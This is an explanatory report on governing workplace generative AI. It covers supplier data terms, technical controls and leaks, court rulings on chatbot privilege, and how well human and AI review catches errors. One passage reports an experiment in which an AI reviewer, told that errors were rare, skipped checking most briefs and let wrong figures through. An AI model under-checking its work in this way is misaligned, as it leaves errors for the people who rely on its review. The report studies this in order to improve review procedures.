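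However, none of these studies compares similar workplaces with and without a ban. A ban may lead some employees to use AI secretly and still reduce total use. Suppose 60 of a company's 100 employees would use AI openly if they could, and 15 would use it secretly under a ban. The ban increases total harm only if each secret user does more than four times as much damage as an open one (60 ÷ 15). That is plausible if people paste medical records into free accounts, but not if they are polishing emails. The company would also lose whatever useful work the other 45 had been doing with AI.

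The evidence against allowing AI use without checks comes mainly from maintainers' reports, but their reasoning applies to offices too. If a manager's team starts sending 30-page reports instead of three-page ones, the manager can either read them all and fall behind or start skimming. The manager has less to read if authors must check their work and keep it short before sending it, and if only risky documents need a second reader. Errors can still get through, as they did at a law firm that had a policy.

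Conditional permission seems the best default if the employer supplies a tool good enough for staff to prefer. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) used two surveys covering 25,000 Danish workers and found that employers' investments, such as in-house chatbots and training, increased adoption. This does not show that staff then give up unapproved tools, though staff without an approved tool have little choice but to use unapproved ones.

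Outright bans are best kept for problems that a later review can't fix, such as confidential data that has already left the company or code that the company can't prove it has the right to use. Requests for exceptions also need quick answers. A named person could answer low-risk requests within two working days, leaving a procedure like Iowa's waiver for serious departures from the rules. The employer would still need technical controls for the most sensitive data, because a written rule can't stop anyone from pasting that data into a chatbot.

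## How do organisations control access, data and records?

When an employee sends a prompt to a hosted chatbot, the text leaves the organisation. What happens to it next depends on the supplier's terms, which are very different for an account the employer pays for and one the employee opened at home.

### After the employee presses Enter

The employee's device encrypts the prompt and sends it to the supplier. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* describes encryption in transit and in storage, which keeps outsiders from reading the text. The supplier can still read it because the model needs the unencrypted text to produce an answer.

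The supplier usually stores prompts and answers, partly to let users return to their conversations and partly to look for misuse. Its staff may read some of what it stores. According to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Enterprise Privacy*, only a small group of OpenAI employees can open business customers' conversations, and only for specific reasons.

The supplier may also use conversations to train later models. A model can occasionally reproduce unusual passages from its training text, and deleting a conversation doesn't remove what a trained model has learned from it.

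Providers may keep data for some time after users delete it. According to OpenAI's entry in Slack's app directory, permanent deletion takes about 30 days, unless the company has legal or security reasons to keep the data. For several months in 2025, a US court hearing a copyright case against OpenAI made the company preserve consumer conversations that users had deleted. National Law Review's *Your AI Conversations Are Not Privileged* (2026) reports that a judge in the same litigation ruled that OpenAI would probably have to produce 20 million ChatGPT logs.

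Some business customers can use zero data retention, in which the supplier discards data immediately after processing it. This makes misuse harder to detect. In August, OpenAI previewed a system to monitor for risky activity while keeping zero retention (Willing, 2026, *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data*).

### Consumer and business terms

Anthropic changed its consumer terms in 2025. Wheeler (2025) explains in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* that the company now trains on conversations unless users switch this off, whereas previously it did so only if they had switched it on. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) sets the retention periods for both choices and excludes commercial plans from the change. OpenAI gives the retention rules for chats in its business products, and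 ConductAtlas quotes the corresponding clause for OpenAI's programming interface (API), which companies use to build OpenAI's models into their own software.

| Product | Does the supplier train on conversations? | How long does it keep them? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Free, Pro and Max | Yes, unless the user opts out | Five years with training on, 30 days with it off |
| ChatGPT Free and Plus | Yes, unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes them, then about 30 days |
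| Gemini app (2025 terms) | Yes, unless the user changes the activity setting | 18 months by default, and up to three years if a human reviewer has seen them |
| Claude's commercial plans | Not by default | Depends on the plan and contract |
| ChatGPT Business and Enterprise | Not by default | Until the user deletes them; Enterprise customers can set a limit of 90 days or more |
| OpenAI's API | Not by default | 30 days, or no storage by agreement |
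| Microsoft 365 Copilot (2025 terms) | Not for its foundation models | As long as the customer's own settings allow |

Claude Pro and ChatGPT Plus are paid accounts, but they come with consumer terms rather than business terms. If an employee pastes a contract into Claude Pro with training switched on, Anthropic may keep it for up to five years. ConductAtlas' *No Sale of Personal Data* reports that Anthropic's January 2026 policy allowed the company to train on conversations flagged for safety review or submitted as feedback, even if the user had opted out.

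A US court order offers a useful standard for judging a contract with an AI supplier. Dominguez Braswell (2026), in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.*, barred both sides in an employment lawsuit from putting confidential material into an AI tool unless its supplier met certain conditions. The contract must prohibit the supplier from training on the material and from disclosing it to third parties, except those essential to the service, who must accept equally strict duties. The supplier must delete the material on request, and whoever uses the tool must keep written proof of these protections. The judge acknowledged that most free and cheap tools would not meet the conditions, which puts people without a lawyer or a corporate budget at a disadvantage.

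### Technical controls and their gaps

Good contract terms protect only the prompts that staff send through the account those terms cover. Organisations use technical controls to direct staff to that account and to limit what they can send.

| Control | What it stops | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Single sign-on, which makes staff log in through their work account | Strangers and former staff using the company's account | An employee logging in to a personal account |
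| A list of approved tools, with other AI sites blocked | Use of unknown tools on office computers | A personal phone, or a new AI feature in approved software |
| A filter that scans prompts for confidential data | Card numbers, patient numbers and other text with a fixed pattern | Secrets in ordinary words |
| Limits on file uploads | Whole spreadsheets and case files | Text that staff paste in a page at a time |
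| Limits on connectors | Searches of entire mailboxes or document stores | A file that an employee attaches by hand |
| Disabled features, such as public links | Leaks through that feature | An answer that someone copies into an email |
| Regional hosting | Storage in a country that a law or client rules out | Processing elsewhere, if the contract covers only storage |
| In-house hosting | Disclosure to an outside supplier | Staff who prefer a better public tool |

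OpenAI's Business plan includes single sign-on and three fixed roles. Its Enterprise plan also lets employers close accounts automatically when people leave and set permissions by group. An employer could therefore turn off web search and connected apps for the payroll team but leave them on for marketing.

Even a small feature such as public links can expose conversations. In the summer of 2025, thousands of ChatGPT conversations appeared in Google's search results because users had shared them and ticked a box that let search engines find them. OpenAI removed the option. An employer that had already disabled sharing would have had no conversations exposed this way.

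Organisations also need to check the limits of regional hosting. OpenAI lets eligible customers store data in ten places, including Japan and India, but offers to run the model in the same region only in the United States and Europe. Under a 2018 law, US authorities can demand data from an American supplier even if it stores the data abroad.

Filters usually run in the browser or on the company's network. A card number is easy to recognise because it has a standard length and its last digit must fit a formula. A filter can also look for the word "confidential", or for passages from documents the company has registered as secret. But a sentence such as "the buyer will walk away above 40 million" contains no telltale pattern. Filters that use a language model are more likely to detect it, but will also block more prompts that are harmless.

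A filter can check only the prompts that pass through it:

share of confidential prompts caught = share sent through the filter × share the filter recognises

In a hypothetical company, 70% of confidential prompts go through the company's network and the filter recognises 90% of those, so it catches 63% of the total. A stricter filter recognises 99%, but it interrupts people so often that they switch to personal phones, and only half of all confidential prompts still go through the network. It therefore catches only about 50% of the total. An employer that judges a filter only on the traffic that passes through it can mistake the stricter filter for the better one.

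Use on phones is the hardest to control. OpenAI's Enterprise plan works with Microsoft Intune, which lets an employer control the ChatGPT app on iPhones and iPads. This helps with the work account, but it doesn't stop an employee from photographing the office screen and asking a personal chatbot about the picture.

### A complaint with health details

A clerk at a hotel company wants a short summary of this complaint for the branch manager:

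> My name is Helen Marsh, booking 40718. I have multiple sclerosis, and on 2 March I asked for a room with a walk-in shower. On 9 May your Leeds hotel gave me one with a bath. I fell getting out, hurt my wrist and missed my infusion at the hospital. I want my £340 back. Call me on 07700 900123.

The clerk opens the approved chatbot through single sign-on, so the company's business terms apply. She tries to attach the customer's whole file, which includes payment records and older letters, but the upload limit blocks it. The company has also turned off the connector to the complaints database for her team, because it would give the tool even more data.

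She pastes in the complaint instead. The filter recognises the phone number and the name of an illness and stops the prompt. European and British data protection law gives health information extra protection, and the manager doesn't need the diagnosis to decide on a refund. The clerk rewrites the prompt:

> Summarise this complaint in two sentences for a manager. [CUSTOMER] asked two months ahead for a room with a walk-in shower because of [ACCESS NEED]. The hotel gave her a room with a bath. She fell getting out, was injured and missed [APPOINTMENT]. She wants a refund of £340.

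The supplier now receives no name, booking number, diagnosis or treatment. The prompt still mentions an injury, and the company can still connect the story to the guest, so the story isn't fully anonymous. But the supplier would find it much harder to identify her.

The filter might have missed the reference to an infusion, which reveals hospital treatment without naming an illness. Automatic redaction can also remove too much. If the filter had deleted the access need, the summary would have said only that the guest disliked her bathroom, and the manager could have overlooked a possible case of disability discrimination. The clerk therefore compares the summary with the original before restoring the name and booking number in the company's own system.

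All of this takes a few minutes longer than photographing the letter with her phone. A tool that suggested the redactions would remove much of the temptation.

### Leaks and their consequences

In the best-known leak, Samsung engineers pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT in 2023. The company responded by banning generative AI tools on its devices and internal networks.

In March 2025 a contractor for the NSW Reconstruction Authority, an Australian state agency that helps people after disasters, uploaded a spreadsheet to ChatGPT. An upload limit could have stopped the file, which had more than 12,000 rows and held data on up to 3,000 flood victims who had applied to a housing programme, including contact details and some health information. The agency announced the breach almost seven months later and had to contact those affected. It had found no sign that anyone had published the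 data.

Exceptions for senior people are another weak point. In January 2026 Politico reported that the acting head of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had uploaded contracting documents marked "for official use only" to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. He had special permission to use the tool, which CISA's parent department blocked for most staff. Automated alerts flagged the uploads only after the documents had left, and officials began reviewing the possible harm.

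Courts have begun to deal with similar breaches in lawsuits, where a protective order limits what each side may do with the other's confidential files. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) reports on a ruling of 2 December against Alan Tillman, whom Airbnb had sued over trademarks. Tillman had given Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, access to a folder containing Airbnb's confidential files without the written certification of safeguards that the order required. He argued that he had uploaded nothing because the files had stayed on his own drive. The judge decided that giving Codex access counted as submitting the files. An employer's rule against "uploading" confidential files should therefore also cover connected folders.

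Bloomberg Government's *Tips for Drafting Protective Orders for AI & Discovery* (2026) warns that disclosing confidential material to a publicly accessible AI tool may be impossible to undo. The plaintiff in *Morgan* appeared to have put confidential material into an AI tool and had ten days to name the tool so that the other side could assess the damage.

### What to log

To investigate a leak or a bad decision, an organisation needs a record of what happened. Here is what the hotel company might record about the clerk's summary.

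| Record | Entry | Why it matters later |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and version | The approved chatbot, the model's version and the time | The supplier may have replaced the model since |
| Prompt | The redacted text, with a link to the original complaint | Shows what left the company and what the model had to work with |
| Output | The summary as the tool produced it | Separates the tool's mistakes from later edits |
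| Reviewer | The clerk, and any corrections she made | Shows whether anyone compared it with the complaint |
| Final use | Sent to the branch manager, who approved the refund | Identifies whom a mistake could have affected |

The complaints system has to record the reviewer and the final use, which the supplier's log won't show. If the tool searches company documents, the log also needs to identify those documents. *The Enterprise AI Governance Layer as a Control Plane* (Sure, 2026) describes a customer-support system that relies on an outdated policy and whose logs lack the detail to show this. Sure recommends recording each document's version, the user's identity and the reason the system allowed, refused or redacted the material.

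Prosecutors may ask for such records too. Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, describes a US Justice Department memo of 3 December that tells prosecutors to consider whether a company's records reliably show what people instructed, what they decided and what the AI system did. The memo creates no new legal duties, but it singles out zero data retention as something companies may have to justify. A company can satisfy both concerns by having the supplier keep nothing and storing its own copy.

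Incomplete records cause problems in civil cases as well. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports that an expert witness's team had used AI prompts to choose which documents she would review. A judge held that the prompts were part of the basis for her opinions, so her side had to disclose them, but nobody had kept a complete record of them.

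Keeping everything also carries risks. Sidley Austin's *When the Meeting Minutes and the AI Transcript Don't Match* (2026) discusses a Delaware ruling from August in which AI transcripts of board meetings became a competing record to the official minutes. Either record can be wrong, so someone should correct the transcript while people still remember the meeting. A company can then delete routine transcripts on a fixed schedule, but it has to stop once it expects a lawsuit.

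### Staff privacy

A full log of prompts can reveal a lot about the people who wrote them. Employees ask chatbots how to handle a difficult manager, whether a symptom is serious and how to word a resignation letter. In *Morgan*, Dominguez Braswell cited research showing that chatbots' conversational style encourages people to disclose more than they would to a search engine.

The law firm Ogletree Deakins suggests that employers may want to monitor staff's conversations with AI to protect confidential and legally privileged information. But close monitoring, like an overly strict filter, can lead staff to use AI on their personal phones instead.

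A reasonable compromise is to record who used which tool and when, but keep full prompts and outputs only for work that affects customers, money or legal rights. The hotel company would keep the clerk's complaint summary but not her request to make an email sound friendlier. The company could require two people, one from outside her department, to agree before anyone opened her other conversations. Staff should know these rules in advance.

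The supplier's settings may not fit this scheme. In ChatGPT Enterprise, the shortest period after which a workspace's chats can be deleted automatically is 90 days, which is a long time to keep an employee's question about a symptom. But 90 days can be too short for a complaint that ends up in court, so the company should store the complaint's log in its own system.

### Are conversations with a chatbot privileged?

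In the United States, attorney-client privilege generally lets people keep confidential discussions with their lawyers out of evidence. A related rule, the work product doctrine, protects material prepared for a lawsuit. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York considered whether either covered a defendant's conversations with Claude.

In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Rakoff (2026) ruled that prosecutors could read reports that a defendant had used Claude to write about his possible defence. Bradley Heppner, an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, wrote the reports after learning that he was under investigation. His lawyers had not suggested that he do so, but he later shared the reports with them. FBI agents seized about 31 of these documents from his home.

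Rakoff found that the documents failed at least two of the three requirements for attorney-client privilege. Claude is not a lawyer, and the conversations were not confidential, because Anthropic's consumer privacy policy allowed the company to train on them and disclose them to third parties, including government regulators. Rakoff found it harder to decide whether Heppner had been seeking legal advice, but concluded that he had not sought it from Claude, which disclaims giving any. Sending the documents to his lawyers afterwards could not make them privileged. Heppner also gave up any privilege over what his lawyers had told him by typing it into Claude.

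The work product argument failed because Heppner had acted on his own and the documents did not reflect his lawyers' strategy at the time. McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026) calls this part of the decision surprising, and other judges have ruled differently.

On the day Rakoff announced his decision, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan refused to order a woman representing herself to hand over her ChatGPT material. In *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc.*, Patti (2026) reasoned that people lose work product protection by disclosing material to an opponent, or in a way likely to reach one, and that AI programs are "tools, not persons". However, Patti had already rejected most of the request as too late, so this reasoning was only an alternative basis for the decision.

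*Morgan* followed in March. Dominguez Braswell pointed out that the federal rule for civil cases protects material prepared by a party, not only by a lawyer, and that Gmail users don't give up all privacy just because Google stores their messages. *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) describes two more such decisions from June. In *Tate*, a Texas court protected ChatGPT conversations even though the party had lawyers. In *Assini*, a New York state court blocked a demand that OpenAI hand over a man's entire account.

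*Warner* doesn't mention *Heppner*, although Lee and colleagues write that all four civil decisions distinguish themselves from it. They are right that the conflict is narrower than it looks. The four decisions protect preparation for a civil case. None of them treats a chatbot as a lawyer or excuses careless handling of other people's data. According to Minerva26's *Your Protective Order Wasn't Written for ChatGPT* (2026), the executive in *Tate* kept his conversations private but had to list every document from the other side that he had entered into the tool.

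A business account might have answered Rakoff's objection about confidentiality, but Claude would still not have been a lawyer. Rakoff suggested that the result could be different if a lawyer had told Heppner to use Claude, because the tool might then have functioned like an expert assisting the lawyer. National Law Review describes the use of a business tool on a lawyer's instructions as unresolved. An employee who wants a chatbot's help with a legal dispute should therefore speak to the company's lawyer first.

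## How should outputs be reviewed, and how many errors does review catch?

A company's records can show who approved a generated draft, but not how many mistakes that person missed. A mistake that passes review and reaches use is an escaped error. The expected number of escaped errors is:

escaped errors = N × e × (1 − d)

N is the number of outputs people use, e is the share that contain an error before review, and d is the share of those faulty outputs that reviewers catch.

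Suppose a company uses 10,000 generated drafts a year and 3% of them are wrong. If staff catch 90% of the 300 wrong drafts, 30 reach customers. The company then switches to a better tool that gets only 1% wrong. Staff now find mistakes so rarely that they read less carefully and catch only half of the 100 wrong drafts, so 50 reach customers, more than with the old tool. Staff would have to catch at least 70% to keep that number from rising above 30.

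A better tool may also lead people to use more drafts. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), AI triples the number of applications an agency reviews while better screening halves the error rate, so harmful approvals rise by 50% (3 × ½ = 1.5).

### Why people check less

Checking less can be a sensible response to a better tool. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who weighs the time spent checking against the time lost if an error is missed. In one example, an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair if the worker finds it, and ten hours to deal with if the worker misses it. Checking then saves time only if more than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. Above that threshold, the worker checks just enough that about 0.85% of drafts go out with an error, whether the tool got 3% or 30% of them wrong, so a better tool saves time without making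 the finished work more accurate. Making errors easier to find, for instance by showing where each figure came from, does improve accuracy.

This changes if the worker trusts the tool too much. Suppose the tool gets 30% of drafts wrong and the worker believes it gets 3% wrong. By Lijo's formula, the worker saves about 12 minutes a draft, but ten times as many errors go uncaught. The total time per draft is 33.5 minutes higher once somebody has dealt with those errors, although the worker's timesheet shows only the saving.

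Automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's answer too readily, can produce this kind of misplaced trust. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled material with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort, or if they viewed AI more favourably.

The strength of automation bias seems to depend on who is checking. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and little knowledge of it, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did tasks from their own jobs, the evidence was much weaker or absent. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which tested AI advice in pathology, put the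 frequency of automation bias at about 7%, and participants generally did better with the AI than without it. Time pressure didn't make the bias more frequent but seemed to make its effects more severe.

Expertise does not fully protect people from being misled by wrong AI output. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, even when the clinicians saw visual explanations.

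### Finding what an output leaves out

Even a careful expert with plenty of time can miss an error of omission. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, considers a lawyer reviewing an AI-drafted court document. The lawyer can check a quotation against the original judgment, but if the draft leaves out a decisive case, nothing in the text shows that it is missing. Williams concludes that the lawyer can find the omission only by redoing the research.

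A reviewer who knows what a document should contain can notice some omissions without redoing the work. For example, a doctor can quickly see that a patient summary has no entry for allergies. But a checklist catches only the omissions that somebody expected. If the patient told a nurse last week that a new medicine had made her faint, and the summary doesn't mention it, the doctor has to read the nurse's notes to find out.

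Different mistakes therefore need different checks. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) matches four kinds of legal mistake with what catches each. Hicks writes for Free Law Project, a non-profit that runs free databases of court records. The table's last column adds a rough equivalent for a business report.

| Mistake | Legal example | What catches it | Equivalent for a business report |
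|---|---|---|---|
| Fake citation | A case that doesn't exist | A citation database | Looking up the source |
| Misstated case | A real case that doesn't support the point | A careful reading of the case | Reading the passage behind the claim |
| Bad law | A real case that a court has since overturned | A citator, which tracks how later courts treated a case | Looking for a newer figure or version |
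| Weak argument | A needless concession, or a strong argument left out | A lawyer who knows the client and the case | Someone who knows the business and what the report is for |

Each row generally takes more knowledge to check than the one above it. Free Law Project's lookup tool can confirm that a case exists, but not that it supports the argument. A reviewer who has confirmed that every cited case exists has therefore covered only the first row, though the document may now feel thoroughly checked.

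Rules on review rarely specify how much review is enough. A model rule for New York's courts tells people to "carefully review" documents they prepared with AI. Williams finds that no body of evidence shows how often each tool fails at each legal task, how serious the failures are, or how likely a reviewer is to notice them. One law firm already had a written policy requiring independent verification when one of its lawyers filed invented material, but the policy did not specify how much checking that tool and task needed.

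### Passages, explanations and full documents

Many tools now display supporting information beside an answer to help users check it. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of supporting information in an experiment with 162 people in the United States. Each person judged 15 AI-generated answers to questions about news articles on threatened species, such as where a study took place or what it found. The researchers had replaced some answers with plausible false ones, so about 30% were wrong.

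One group of 54 could open the full article. A second saw the three paragraphs that a search program ranked most relevant to the answer. The third saw an AI model's explanation of the answer. The last two columns of the table are estimates based on the study's average accuracy and acceptance rates.

| Supporting information | Time per correct judgement | Judgements that were correct | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers rejected |
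|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | About 74% | About 9% |
| Three passages | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | About 81% | About 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | About 41% | About 2% |

People given AI explanations missed more than half of the wrong answers. Their overall accuracy was still close enough to the other two groups' that the differences could be due to chance, because they accepted nearly everything and most of the answers were correct. If the same catch rates applied to the company's 300 wrong drafts, reviewers would miss about 79 with full documents, 58 with passages and 179 with AI explanations. They could miss more in practice, since people who rarely find an error may stop looking.

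The explanations were one-sided because the researchers had instructed the model to justify every answer, including the false ones, although it sometimes argued against them anyway. They told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. Explanations that gave the case for and against each answer might do less damage. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), summarising earlier research, notes that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when they make checking easy compared with doing the task alone.

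Passages were a good compromise for simple answers. For lists and summaries, which drew on more of the article, people with the full text were the most accurate, although their lead over the passages group could have been due to chance. Passages are also poorly suited to finding omissions, because the search program used the answer as part of its query and so favoured paragraphs about what the answer mentioned over paragraphs about what it left out.

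The participants were members of the public with little reason to care about the articles, so professionals checking their own work may be harder to mislead.

### Learning from errors

People become more cautious when they see a tool fail. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. One, three or five of the attempts failed, depending on the group. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success.

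The average bid fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. If participants had expected to succeed as often as the tool did in the demonstration, the tool would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents to them. Bids therefore fell by 6 cents while the tool's value fell by 20. This may be partly because participants had to write their own prompts and could lose money, which would have kept even the highest bids down.

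The researchers expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones, because failures on easy diagrams are more surprising. The average bids were 23 and 25 cents, a difference that could be due to chance.

This experiment measured willingness to use a tool, not skill at finding its errors, and participants saw every failure. At work, people learn about a tool's errors only when somebody finds them. A tool whose mistakes are hard to spot will therefore seem more reliable than it is, so people may check it less.

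*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked at least sometimes, but only 13% said they always did. A quarter compared the output with other sources, such as a web search. About 11% said they checked if something looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. That approach misses mistakes that look plausible, such as a wrong birthday.

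Some respondents had stopped checking as they came to trust the tool, and others felt that checking defeated the purpose of using it. The figures may be too high, since people often overstate how careful they are. Respondents disliked general warnings that AI makes mistakes and preferred direct advice to verify the results, but the survey didn't test whether either message changes what people do.

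### AI reviewers

An organisation can also have an AI model check outputs before a person sees them. Researchers measure how well this works by planting errors in documents and counting how many the model finds.

AI reviewers vary widely in how many errors they catch. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in machine-learning papers and had two older downloadable models review them. The models caught 12.1% of the errors, or 22.2% when also told to verify claims. When given text-only versions, they described figures they had not received in half of their reviews. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports higher catch rates of 45% to 50% for other systems, and *To Err Is Human* (2025) reports 60% of 90 errors.

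*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested leading models and two commercial review tools on 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and together they caught 93. Litvak had created each of the seven errors that every system missed by deleting information from a paper.

Combining systems also combines their false alarms, which Litvak did not measure. *To Err Is Human* examined 316 problems that its AI checker had flagged and confirmed 263 (83%) as genuine mistakes, but someone also has to read the 17% that were not confirmed.

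Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, examined whether a second reviewer should be a different model from the first. The study used 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts in Korean, logged as output from Claude Opus 4.6. Each contained five planted errors. Two separate reviews by Claude found 64 of the 150 errors (42.7%), while one review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 85 (56.7%).

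That was the mixed pair's best result, and 65 errors still got past both reviewers. The pair's other runs went as low as 44.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may come as much from using a stronger reviewer as from using a different one. Song also matched findings to errors automatically, partly through Korean keywords, which may have undercounted the errors Claude found because many of its reviews were in English.

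Omissions were hard to find here too. Four models caught 14% to 21% of omissions in a single review, compared with 35% to 58% of factual errors. Litvak's scores were higher, which suggests that newer models catch more errors overall, but the papers and errors were different, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

An AI reviewer may also check less if its instructions make errors sound rare. Lijo tested this with 40 short financial briefs, each containing nine figures from company filings. Twelve of the briefs contained a wrong figure. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up any figure. It was told to count each lookup as three minutes of work and each missed error as ten hours.

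When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate of 30%, it checked thoroughly and missed no errors. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it looked up no figures in 29 of the 40 briefs and missed nine of the twelve wrong figures. Skipping the check made sense at the false rate, because looking up all nine figures in a brief took 27 minutes, while a 3% chance of losing ten hours is an expected loss of only 18 minutes. At the true rate, the expected loss was 180 minutes.

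Whenever the reviewer looked up a line that showed a figure was wrong, it corrected the figure. Lijo also tried telling the reviewer to treat the stated error rate as unverified, but it still missed seven of the twelve errors. A company that sets up an AI reviewer should therefore specify what it must look up and leave out reliability claims that nobody has measured. The test involved one model and a few briefs, and people might respond differently.

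### A review procedure

To set up a procedure for reviewing the record summaries its doctors use, the hospital could start by sorting them according to what would happen if they were wrong. A summary that helps a clerk book a routine appointment needs less checking than one that helps a doctor choose a medicine.

For the second kind, checking everything may take as long as writing the summary by hand. Williams lists options for a lawyer in that position, including doing without the tool, using it only for parts that are easy to verify, and redoing the work in full. The hospital could have the tool list test results and dates, which a doctor can quickly compare with the record, and let the doctor decide which matter.

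Low-stakes summaries might eventually need no individual review, but the hospital would need evidence for that. To be 95% confident that a tool's error rate is below a given limit, the hospital needs to check roughly three divided by that limit summaries carefully and find no errors, which is about 300 summaries for a limit of 1%. If the supplier replaces the model, the count should start again.

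Before reading a high-stakes summary, the doctor should list from the record what it must include, such as allergies, current medicines and abnormal results. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people relied less on AI when they made their own decision before seeing its answer. The doctor should then compare each statement in the summary with the record, paying attention to doses, dates and words like "not". A link from each statement to its source would make this faster.

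Next, the doctor checks whether the summary omits anything on the list. The doctor also reads part of the record in full, such as the latest nursing notes, to find omissions that no one could have predicted when making a list. This repeats some of the tool's work, but much less than writing the summary from scratch would.

The hospital can measure how well all this works by planting known errors. If it plants 50 and doctors catch 40, the estimated catch rate is 80%, although with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 66% to 90%. The hospital can then estimate how many real errors escaped:

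escaped errors = errors found × (1 − d) ÷ d

If doctors found 24 real errors in the same period, about six more escaped (24 × 0.2 ÷ 0.8).

Half of the planted errors should be omissions. If doctors catch 24 of 25 wrong facts but only 16 of 25 omissions, the 80% average hides their weakness in catching omissions, which most needs attention. The planted errors should also be as hard to spot as real ones. In Lijo's test, the AI reviewer caught 89% of figures taken from the wrong company, which left a visible duplicate in the draft, but only 44% to 67% of other kinds of errors. To protect patients, the hospital should plant errors only in copies of old records.

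The hospital should record who reviewed each summary, how long the review took and what the reviewer corrected. These records would show whether the catch rate falls at the end of a shift or when the workload rises. Telling doctors which planted errors they missed may also keep them alert, because they would not otherwise know they had missed them. In the EU, human review can also affect whether published text needs a label.

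### Limiting what enters review

A careful review procedure helps little if reviewers don't have time to follow it. Naito expresses the limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items, L is the time each one needs and C is the time reviewers have. A reviewer with 40 hours a week can spend 30 minutes on each of 80 drafts. If 160 arrive, the reviewer can either leave half unread or spend 15 minutes on each.

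Lijo's model suggests that halving review time to handle twice as many drafts can let through more than five times as many errors. If an error takes 15 minutes to find on average, a 30-minute review catches about 86% of errors and a 15-minute review about 63%. With 3% of drafts wrong, the number of missed errors rises from about 16 to 88 in a 50-week year. Research cited by Naito offers some real-world evidence of this effect. When promotions cut the time patent examiners had for each application, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

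Naito is mainly concerned with institutions that anyone can send work to, such as patent offices, courts and academic journals. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI drafting. Hiring can't keep up if such growth continues. If the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones overload by only 2.6 years.

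Screening submissions by quality doesn't solve the problem either, according to Naito. An AI screener can make mistakes that someone has to check, and a human screener uses up the time the institution is trying to save. Naito proposes controlling how much material enters review without judging its content. The institution would score each submission on things it can count, such as pages, patent claims and references. It would also cap the hours spent on review and limit how much each person can submit without extra cost.

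A person who exceeds that allowance or makes an unusually large submission would have to spend time. In Naito's illustration, the applicant waits at an office that checks their identity. The wait is two hours multiplied by the ratio of the submission's score to the normal limit, so a score of eight times the limit would mean 16 hours. Naito doesn't recommend this version, because it would be hardest on disabled people and those who live far away, while wealthy applicants could pay others to wait.

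In a simulation, the design delayed overload by a median of three years compared with adding reviewers alone. The inputs were assumptions, since nobody has tried the design. Most of the advantage disappears if applicants learn to beat the score within about six years, and Naito thinks AI might help them do it in one or two. Limits on submissions per person held up better.

A study of drug applications shows why counting cannot replace expertise. *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (Eser, Gozin and colleagues, 2025) describes using an AI tool to draft summaries of laboratory and animal studies for two applications to the US drug regulator. For one application, the tool wrote first drafts from 18,870 pages in 3.7 hours, compared with an estimated 100 hours by hand.

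An experienced regulatory writer then scored the drafts. Correctness was above 89% throughout. But the toxicology summaries scored only 32% and 59% for completeness, and 7% and 37% for emphasis, because they described methods at length and gave important findings too little weight. Every summary left out a required analysis of the doses used in the studies. Eser and colleagues report no critical errors, although their definition of a critical error includes omitting that analysis. The model dates from 2024, so a current tool might do better. The tool's supplier co-wrote the study, but it had no reason to exaggerate the omissions.

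A page count would not have revealed that the dose analysis was missing. A system that charges for length could even encourage people to omit such analyses. Naito's proposal therefore can't replace expert review, and Naito doesn't intend it to. It is meant to ensure that experts have enough time for each document, which is especially important when the main faults are omissions.

Most employers don't need a scoring system, because they decide how many drafts their staff produce. They can cap the drafts per reviewer and delay the rest. Naito excludes AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff for a similar reason.

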